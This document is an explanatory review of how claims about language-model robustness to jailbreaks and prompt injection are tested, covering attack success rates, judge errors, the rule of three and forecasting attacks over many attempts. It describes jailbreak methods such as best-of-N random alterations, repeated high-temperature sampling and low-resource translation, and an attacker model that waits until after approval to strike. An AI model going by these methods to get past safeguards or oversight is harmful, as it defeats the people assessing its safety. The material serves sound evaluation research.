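Kurakin and colleagues describe a public contest, reported by Dziemian and colleagues earlier that year, in which people attacked leading models through an interactive website and repeatedly got past their defences. When testers later tried attacks from the contest on newer models, the success rates were under 1% for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. These low rates don't establish that the newer models solved the problem, because the testers used transferred attacks, which people had written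 against other models. However inventive the contestants were, their old attacks are a static attack set for any model released later.

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues asked whether prompt injection was solved or the attacks were too weak. Their 100 scenarios draw on 249 software tools from 53 fields, such as weather, banking and recipes. Gemini wrote the tools, the users' requests and the attackers' goals. Fixed rules and further checks by Gemini then filtered out bad ones.

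The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt. The columns show which model ran the attacking swarm. The first four result columns cover only the first 150 queries, and the last covers all 320.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
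| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If testers had attacked Gemini 4 Argon with only the three Flash models, they could have made 45,000 queries without a single success. They would also have had good reason to trust the attack, since Gemini 3.8 Flash broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 89 scenarios and each of the three models from other companies in at least 93. Yet a claim that Argon resists such attacks would have been false, as the swarm running on Argon itself showed. In Mayo's terms, the Flash models gave a severe test only for weaknesses that an attacker of their ability can find.

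The strongest attack had not reached its limit either. It succeeded against Argon in 13 scenarios with 150 queries and in 34 with 320, slightly more than double the number of queries. By Carlini and colleagues' doubling check, the search was still too short, so a longer one would probably have succeeded in more scenarios.

A newer attacker isn't always a stronger one. Averaged over all seven models, the swarm did exactly as well with Gemini 3.6 Flash as with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Kurakin and colleagues examined whether scores on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, are a better guide to an attacker's strength. Across five attackers, higher scores went with more successful injections, with only small exceptions. If the pattern holds, developers could report their attacker's strength on a common scale. But five attackers are too few to rely on, and one of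 them, Argon, scored 87.4% while the others scored between 22% and 55%.

Kurakin and colleagues also don't report repeated runs of the experiment. In a separate comparison with apparently the same settings, they report Gemini 3.6 Flash's resistance to Gemini 3.8 Flash as 17%, not 11%, so differences of a few points in the table may mean nothing. They didn't attack any Claude or OpenAI models, so the results don't show whether the attack would also have worked on the versions of Claude that scored under 1%.

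The contrast between under 1% and 34% doesn't isolate the attacker's strength, because the scenarios also differed, with harmless goals that a model may be more willing to pursue. Comparing attackers within the table is cleaner because the scenarios and the number of queries stay the same.

### Attackers that train with the defender

OpenAI has tried another way to build a stronger attacker. According to Kurakin and colleagues, it uses self-play with GPT-Red, the attacking model that Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2026. In self-play, attacker and defender improve by competing with each other during training. This should help with the problem the RAISED researchers ran into, because the attacker can start learning while the defender still makes many mistakes.

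Self-play makes a low success rate harder to interpret, though. The 0.05% success rate of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that the defender has become very hard to attack in general, or only that it has learned to resist GPT-Red. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defence with the attack used to train it is likely to overestimate its robustness. Kurakin and colleagues add that attackers trained by reward tend to produce attacks with little variety, which would make the problem worse.

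If GPT-5.6 Sol did train against GPT-Red, OpenAI could tell the two explanations apart by freezing the finished model and having a different kind of attacker try to break it, such as a swarm like Kurakin and colleagues' or a group of people who have never seen GPT-Red's attacks. If the new attackers also failed nearly every time, the low rate would be much better evidence of robustness.

### Unclaimed bounties

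A company can also offer a bug bounty, a payment to anyone who reports a working attack. A working attack refutes the company's robustness claim. The company may be tempted to advertise that nobody has collected the bounty, but outsiders can't tell from this whether a hundred experts tried for months or nobody tried.

The size of the prize affects who attempts an attack. Suppose a specialist would need 200 hours to attack the email assistant properly, values that time at $100 an hour, and expects a one in four chance of success. The attempt costs $20,000, so it makes financial sense only for a prize above $80,000. A $20,000 bounty could stay unclaimed for years even though one in four serious attempts would succeed. Someone who does find an attack may also sell it or use it instead of reporting it, or may learn that the company's rules exclude it.

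A contest like the one Nasr and colleagues ran is more informative than an unclaimed bounty, because the organisers know how many people entered and how many attacks they submitted. A company could publish the same figures for its bounty. It could also add a deliberately weakened copy of the assistant to the programme without saying which copy is weakened. If somebody broke the weakened copy within a week and the real one lasted a year, the company would have some evidence that capable people had been trying. If the weakened copy also lasted a year, the unclaimed prize would be no evidence of robustness.

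## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate (ASR) can refute a claim such as "attackers achieve fewer than 1% of their goals" only if the claim and the test concern the same quantity, and often they don't. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published ASR comparisons either involve different quantities or measure the right quantity badly.

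### Estimates and estimands

They use a clinical trial to explain the problem. Researchers assign patients at random to a standard treatment or a new one, and three years later 40% of the first group and 65% of the second are alive. These percentages describe the people in the trial, but a doctor wants to know what share of patients in general would survive three years under each treatment. That unknown share is the estimand, and the trial's percentage is an estimate of it. Higher survival alone doesn't show that the new treatment is better, because it may have worse side effects or cost too much.

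Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates (ASRs) should be compared only if the quantities they are meant to estimate are worth comparing and the ASRs measure those quantities accurately. They found comparisons in jailbreak research that were much like comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one. Nobody would accept that comparison, however many patients took part.

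To pin down the estimand, they propose a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts:

- **A success criterion**, which determines whether a given response to a given request counts as undesirable behaviour.
- **A distribution of goals**, which describes what attackers want and how often they want it.
- **Conditions**, which cover the attacker's method, information, resources and constraints.

For the email assistant, success might mean that a document reaches an address outside the company. The goals might be the documents thieves usually look for, and the conditions might allow 50 emails per document. Testers can't apply the ideal criterion or try every goal, so they use a judge and a finite list of goals.

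A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Testers could define an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure this perfectly, without learning anything about safety.

The distribution of goals is the hardest part to carry over from medicine, because attackers can pick whichever goal is easiest, whereas patients don't choose their illnesses. One distribution that Chouldechova and colleagues consider reasonable is that of the harmful requests people send to a deployed system. An ASR for those requests estimates how often the system misbehaves in ordinary use, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

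### One response or the best of 392

An attack success rate is usually the share of the attacker's goals that were achieved, so it depends on how many attempts each goal gets. The name is misleading because it suggests the share of attempts that succeeded.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Their own attack varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searched for text to add to each request. They reported an attack success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG, but they generated only one response per request for GCG. For their own method, they generated 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to choose the most promising one for the judge.

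The number of attempts alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose each response to a request has the same probability p of being a success, independently of the others. The probability that one response fails is 1 − p, so the probability that k responses all fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.01 and k is 392, this comes to 0.98. A request the model refuses 99 times out of 100 would almost certainly count as a success for the method with 392 responses and a failure for the method with one. The table gives the result for other values.

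| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 92.3% | Almost 100% |

So the figures of 89% and 31% don't show which method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison. GCG improves its added text over 500 steps, so testers could try 392 of the versions it produces and count a goal as achieved if any of them works.

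They also repeated part of the experiment, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. On Llama 2 13B, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

The success rate over 49 attempts can change while the single-attempt rate stays the same. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. Its success rate is 20% with either one attempt or 49. If it instead complies with every request one time in five, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but almost every request succeeds within 49 attempts. The real change was less extreme. At more random settings, the chance of success fell for many requests, but more of the requests that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance.

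For the same reason, putting an average success rate into the formula doesn't give the right answer for a whole list of goals. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true of an attacker who learns from each failure. Attempts may even be near copies of each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that one of its attacks had sent the same text a hundred times to a model with its randomness turned off, and reran the whole experiment with the randomness on.

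### Elaborate attacks and plain repetition

If extra attempts help this much, some of an elaborate jailbreak's success may come from the number of attempts. In 2024, Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave the methods around 50 attempts at each request but sent the plain request, their baseline, only once.

Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, sending each of the 160 requests unaltered to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0, a highly random setting. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. Repeating the request might therefore work about as well as the best of these methods and better than most. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a new attack and allows it many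 attempts should show that it beats plain repetition.

They used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so they warn against comparing the 83% directly with the 88%. A later experiment gives a stronger reason for caution. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 other plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They counted a request as successful if any response succeeded, and got very different rates from different judges:

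| Judge | Share of requests counted as successful |
|---|---|
| A search for common refusal phrases | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A language model following written criteria | 50% |
| One researcher's informal reading | About 42% |

Chouldechova and colleagues used the same classifier, and it gave almost twice the rate that a human reader did. Nguyen and colleagues found that some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. A temperature of 2.0 would probably produce more text like that, so the 83% may be much too high and can't establish that repetition nearly matches the best jailbreak.

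Repeating the requests clearly raised the success rate, though. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request to the same model only once, none of the three automated judges counted any successes. Even the informal figure of 42% is a large increase, although it rests on one person's judgement and concerns a small, old model. A low success rate on the first attempt is weak evidence of how often a user who keeps asking will succeed.

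Researchers disagree about how to compare attacks fairly. *Fair ASR* (2026) gives every attack the same number of calls to the target model and shows that the ranking can depend on the number chosen. Nguyen and colleagues saw the ranking of two attacks reverse on Vicuna, another old model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for one that wraps the request in a story. When both could produce at most five responses, the story attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. But they also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole change.

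*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) instead runs each attack with the settings its designers published, because a common limit might keep the attack from working as intended. It separately reports the resources each attack uses. This is reasonable for reproducing an attack, but a claim that a model resists attack needs a stated budget, and the tester should use whichever method does best within it.

Publishing success rates for a range of budgets would satisfy both sides, and it need not require extra tests. If testers keep every response, they can calculate the success rate for a smaller number of attempts. Suppose 2 out of 100 responses to a request were successes. A random 10 of those responses would include at least one success 19% of the time. A team that allowed 100 attempts could then compare its results at 10 attempts with those of a team that allowed only 10. This works for repeated sampling,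 but not for an attack whose later attempts build on its earlier ones.

### Test goals that aren't harmful

An ASR can also be high because the test includes requests that a model has no reason to refuse. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the plain requests succeeded on the first attempt between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and between 80% and 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to find out why. One request in the "adult content" category was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" They argue that answering it would not break the companies' rules under any reasonable reading.

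They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. One request clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many began with "Can you", so a model could say it was able to help and ask for more details without breaking the policy. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had taken it as evidence that the models failed to follow OpenAI's ban. The rate can't show that if most of the requests didn't clearly ask for anything banned.

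The 83% success rate for plain repetition comes from the same 160 requests, so some of those successes may be harmless answers to harmless questions. Others may be errors by the judge.

Comparisons between categories have a related problem. A model might have a higher ASR for hate speech than for fraud only because the hate speech requests were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a novice's exam in one subject and a graduate's exam in another.

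Harmless goals can be appropriate in tests of prompt injection such as Kurakin and colleagues', where an attack succeeds if the model takes an action that its user didn't request. But a model's compliance with harmless requests doesn't show that it gives dangerous help.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even with well-chosen goals, the judge will make mistakes. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. If each goal gets one response, the expected ASR is

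E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems. Attacks succeed half the time on both, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. But the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system's responses, and 76% and 16% on the second's, so the expected ASR is 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. A customer would see a 14-point advantage that doesn't exist, and couldn't detect the error from the judge's overall accuracy.

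Changing the judge can change one system's ASR more than another's. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the ASR of a jailbreak on two Claude models with two judges. A rule-based judge gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

The type of attack matters too. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Across three models, its ASR was 96.0% when measured by the search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when measured by the language model with written criteria. Of the 50 Vicuna responses they examined, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

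If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Suppose the measured ASR is 3%, the FPR is 2% and the TPR is 90%. The estimated true rate is 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. A thousand attacks would then include about 11 real successes. The judge would count about 10 of these as successes, along with about 20 of the 989 failures, so two thirds of the reported successes would be false.

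False alarms matter most when a system is robust, because most attacks fail and the judge has many more chances to count a failure as a success than to miss a real success. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true ASR below about 17% and understates any above it. A developer who claimed an ASR below 2% could therefore reasonably dispute a measured ASR of 3%.

But the correction is sensitive to the judge's FPR. If the FPR were 1% instead of 2%, the same measured 3% would imply a true rate of about 2.2%, and the developer's claim would probably be false. If the FPR were 3%, the estimated true rate would be zero. To measure the FPR precisely enough to test the claim, people would have to label many hundreds of failed attacks and check how often the judge counted them as successes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable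 when a judge is weak, because the formula then divides by a small number.

The error rates must also come from responses like the ones in the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with hazardous requests. Its automated judges classed 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks as unsafe. On a separate set of human-labelled responses, the judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

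These figures can't all describe the same responses. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of 37.9% even if no attack worked. With the published error rates, the formula gives a true rate of about −42%, which is impossible. The judges must have flagged a far smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark itself, but the published figures don't show what that share was. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They think comparing each model with a fixed reference model removes some of the error, though only the part that affects all models alike.

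### False successes from repeated attempts

Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, and each goal gets 50 independent attempts, it will report success on 39.5% of goals even when no attack has worked. The calculation is the same as before, with the judge's error rate in place of the attacker's success rate. A judge that looks reliable on single responses can therefore be too unreliable for a test that counts a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds, so testers need to check how often it misjudges whole goals.

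*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found signs of this in practice. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them (22%). The researchers then multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of flagged responses that the labelers had confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling fell from the highest ASR to the lowest.

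The title refers to four other judges, which did only slightly better than chance on a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses. This result applies to difficult cases. People labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged, so the test left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise, as well as any harmful responses that the first judge had missed.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. The same researchers found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A single judge can also give different verdicts on the same response, so *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a success only if the judge confirms it in every repeated check. This removes many random false positives, but not the mistakes a judge makes every time, and it may discard real successes that the judge confirms only sometimes.

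*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that specially written text can raise the scores a language model gives as a judge. This can happen without anyone intending it. An attacking program that gets its rewards from the judge may learn to write attacks that produce convincing nonsense, because the judge rewards that as well as real success. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend using a different judge for the final count.

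### Rate claims that a test can refute

A claim about a rate can be refuted if its author fixes the goals, the number of attempts and the success criterion, and chooses a judge whose errors are small or known. The email assistant's maker could claim that an attacker who sends up to 50 emails per document will obtain fewer than 5% of the 200 documents on a list. The mail server's log would serve as the judge. If testers obtained 40 of the documents (20%) within that limit, the claim would be false.

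The claim has to include the number of attempts. Suppose the maker had said only that attacks succeed less than 2% of the time, and testers obtained 80 of the 200 documents using 50 emails per document. The maker could reply that it meant 2% of emails. If each email had a 1% chance of success, testers would obtain about 80 documents, so the result would be consistent with the claim.

Claims about jailbreaks depend on a judge that is less certain than a mail log, but a critic can refute an upper limit on the success rate without correcting all of the judge's errors. People can read the responses that the judge counted as successes and discard the false ones. If the rate of confirmed successes is still well above the limit, the claim is false, because any successes the judge missed would only raise the rate. A developer needs more evidence to support the claim, because people must also check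 a sample of the responses that the judge counted as failures.

To refute a claim that one model is more robust than another, testers need the same goals, attempts and success criterion for both models, and the judge's error rates for each. Without those rates, the judge's errors could account for all of a small difference in ASR. Nasr and colleagues followed a different test procedure for each defence they attacked and state that the resulting rates aren't necessarily comparable, so their 96% against MetaSecAlign and 71% against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro don't show which defence is better. Refuting a claim about a single defence takes much less evidence, and the 96% still contradicts any claim that attackers succeed against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time on those tasks.

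## How far a test without successful attacks can be generalised

Suppose testers send the email assistant 300 malicious emails and none of them works. The measured success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher, since the 301st email might succeed. Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple rule for calculating how high the risk could still be in such cases.

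### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If n attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The rule comes from finding the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If all n attack attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is approximately 3/n, which is 1% for 300 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this rule when n is above 30.

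The bound means that if the attack success rate were 1% or more, 300 attempts would all fail at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is below 1% with 95% probability, because that probability also depends on how plausible low rates were before the test.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all 520, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have only a 0.5% chance of refusing them all, but at a rate of 0.1% the chance would be 59.4%. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but hardly any evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

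Attempts are often less independent than they look, because many test lists consist of variations on a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of attempts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 attempts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 emails would then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to roughly 3.4%. For repeated attempts at one goal, *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends counting the distinct responses, so 100 attempts that produce only a handful of different responses shouldn't count as 100.

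### Repeated attempts and uneven scenarios

Even a success rate of 1% per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. By the repeated-attempt formula, an attacker with 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To bring that probability below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.05%. Testers would need about 5,840 attempts without a success to show this with the same confidence.

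These calculations assume that every scenario is equally hard. The table shows the share of scenarios an attacker breaks with more attempts against three systems that all fail on 1% of first attempts.

| How the failures are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| A tenth of scenarios fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
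| One scenario in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Testers who make one attempt per scenario can't distinguish between these systems, because their result and any bound they derive from it concern only the average. The third system's weakness is concentrated, so although it looks safest in the table, it is safest only against an attacker who needs a particular scenario to work.

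To see how failures are spread, testers have to repeat attempts within each scenario and report the results in full. Kaur gives an old example of incomplete reporting, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can estimate from this, with 95% confidence, that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts can produce such a response. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often responses go wrong.

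Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much the spread can vary between real models. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to several small open-weight models. When each model gave only its single most predictable response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests, and Phi-4 to 1.0%. They then sampled 10,000 responses to each request. The share of requests with at least one harmful response was 74.0% for Llama, 63.9% for Qwen and 27.1% for Phi-4.

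Judge errors may have inflated these figures, since one false alarm per 10,000 responses would count 63% of requests as successes. The same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so it can't have made errors that often on all the models, though it may have made more on some than on others.

### Attackers choose their attempts

The rule of three applies to further attempts drawn in the same way as those in the test. Carlini and colleagues imagine a one-in-a-billion failure. A million random cases without a failure would give an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate. That bound is correct for random cases, but it does not limit how often an attacker who deliberately chooses the failing case will succeed.

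Kaur makes the general point that a test without successful attacks on requests drawn from one distribution, Q, limits the failure rate only for Q. It sets no limit for another distribution, P, because P may consist almost entirely of requests that Q hardly ever includes. Testing more requests from Q doesn't help. The tester needs a separate reason to think that the system fails at similar rates on both distributions, and an attacker who studies the defence is looking for requests on which it fails more often.

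In the Gemini tests by Kurakin and colleagues, weaker models made 45,000 failed queries. Treating these as independent attempts would give an upper bound of one in 15,000 on the success rate per query for Gemini 4 Argon, or at most about one expected success in the next 15,000 queries. Argon's own swarm broke 13 scenarios within that many queries.

One response is to count attackers instead of attempts. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each informed by the last, has carried out one trial, and that a second trial requires somebody to start from scratch. With so few trials, the bound is much weaker. If five independent teams attack the email assistant and all fail, the exact 95% upper bound on the next team's chance of success is 45%. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 teams, and it would still apply only to teams with similar skills and tools.

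An attack campaign that fails can be strong evidence of robustness if, like any severe test, it would probably have broken a weak system but not a sound one. Kaur gives an example with invented rates, in which a campaign breaks 90% of systems with an elevated risk and 10% of those with an acceptable risk. One failure by this campaign is as informative as about 4,400 harmless responses to prompts from a fixed list, when the list is used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Researchers could estimate the first percentage for a real team by planting weaknesses for it to find, but the second is harder to measure.

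Attackers can also choose when to act. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who does nothing during a system's assessment and attacks once the system is approved. During the assessment, the system behaves as it would if there were no attacker, so no statistical test can detect the danger, however many trials it includes. Suppose the assessors approve a sound system 95% of the time and then stop watching for 1,000 tasks. If harm occurs on 1% of tasks normally and 50% under attack, the attacker would cause about 465 extra harmful events on average.

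Singh tried this on simulated banking tasks, where attacks that started after approval caused an average of 1.98 extra security violations per four tasks. In another experiment, a language model acting as the attacker worked out from unreliable hints when approval had probably happened. On average, it put the probability that approval had happened at 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards.

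This matters most for claims based on quiet periods, such as "no incidents during a six-month trial". A red team attacks the system without waiting for criminals to act, but its results also go out of date once attackers learn something new. Singh proposes monitoring the system after approval and withdrawing the approval if violations accumulate. Against an attacker who could see how the monitor worked, this cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, though the agent also carried out fewer tasks.

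### Forecasting success over many attempts

If the attack stays the same, testers may be able to predict the results of many attempts from a few. In December 2024, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, described an attack that sends randomly altered versions of a request until one works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of harmful requests when asked once without alterations, and with 78% within 10,000 altered attempts. For most models, the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

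−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model's results. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the ASR for up to 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final ASRs, and underestimating the ASR is more dangerous for a developer than overestimating it.

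The power law was puzzling because, for any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced it to variation between requests. If the success rates of different requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share still unbroken after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. Attackers break the easy requests quickly, and the few very hard ones slow the average down. Schaeffer and colleagues explained that Llama 3 8B had not followed the power law in the earlier study because the attack broke every request within the limit, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

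Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They make n attempts at each request and use the variation in success rates to estimate a number α. The forecast for a larger number of attempts, N, is

share unbroken after N = share unbroken after n × (n/N)^α

For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts that 20% will be unbroken after 1,000. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 had an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler method's average error was 12.04 points, largely because it assumed that a request unbroken after 100 attempts would never be broken.

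Feng and colleagues' formula makes the opposite assumption, that every request has some chance of success. Its predicted ASR and the power law's therefore always approach 100% as attempts increase. Hughes and colleagues suggested that their trends mean the attack may eventually succeed on any request, but either formula would imply this whatever the data. The prediction would be wrong for a request to send a document if the email assistant has no means of sending one.

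*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the exponent b is constant. In tests on small open-weight models, b rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. A five-parameter mathematical model from the physics of glass fitted better. Biroli used 100 variations of each request to predict the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000. The predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method on the same two models.

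These forecasts did not save any testing, however, because Biroli collected 30,000 responses per request (300 to each of the 100 variations) to predict the outcome of 10,000. People who checked one model's responses agreed with only 14% of the main judge's positive verdicts. But the forecasts were about as accurate with a stricter judge, so the shape of the curve seems more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

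### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Developers also want to know about failures that may not occur in a test but will occur among billions of uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate them from near misses. For each request in a test, they measure the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful output, even if it hasn't done so yet. They then look at how quickly the probabilities rise among the ten highest. Extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests that these values will lie roughly on a straight line after a suitable transformation. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

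In tests of misuse that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% were. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 would count as accurate if the true value were one in 100. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

Measuring such small probabilities directly takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often. If a harmful response is 100 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

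The weakness of this approach is that the altered model may rarely produce some of the failures that the original is prone to. The estimate can then vary wildly or collapse, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model by sampling only from the original and concentrating on partly written responses that seem to be heading towards a failure. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that existing methods for the rarest failures can be biased or estimate zero. A zero from one of these methods therefore needs as much scrutiny as a zero from ordinary testing.

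### What would refute a forecast

A forecast that an attack will break 89% of a list of requests within 1,000 attempts is easy to test. If the forecaster states a margin of error beforehand, anyone with access to the model can run the attack and see whether the result falls outside it. Forecasts for billions of requests are harder to check before release. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on sets of requests up to three orders of magnitude larger than the original sets, because simulating a full deployment would have cost too much. Beyond that range, only deployment could show that a forecast was wrong.

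An accurate forecast can also mislead people about a model's robustness. Feng and colleagues note that their fitted numbers apply to one combination of attack, model, judge and requests, and may change with any of them. On GPT-4.1 mini, random alterations were less successful than a trained attacking model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt, and Biroli's model doesn't cover attacks that build on earlier attempts.

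Hughes and colleagues' results show how far off a forecast can be when the attack changes. Their random alterations needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach an attack success rate of 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they combined the alterations with a jailbreak from another family, they needed only 274 attempts to reach the same rate. A developer who had used the curve for random alterations to claim that attackers need thousands of attempts would have been right about that attack, but would have overestimated the work required for the combined attack by a factor of about 22.

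The curve for a known attack is more useful to a critic than to a developer. Attackers can always use a known method, so its success rate is a minimum for what they can achieve. If the email assistant's developer claims that fewer than 10% of documents will leak within 1,000 attempts, and the forecast from 100 attempts is 30%, the critic has good reason to run the other 900. A forecast of 3% would be much weaker evidence for the claim than 30% is against it, because the next attacker may use a different method.

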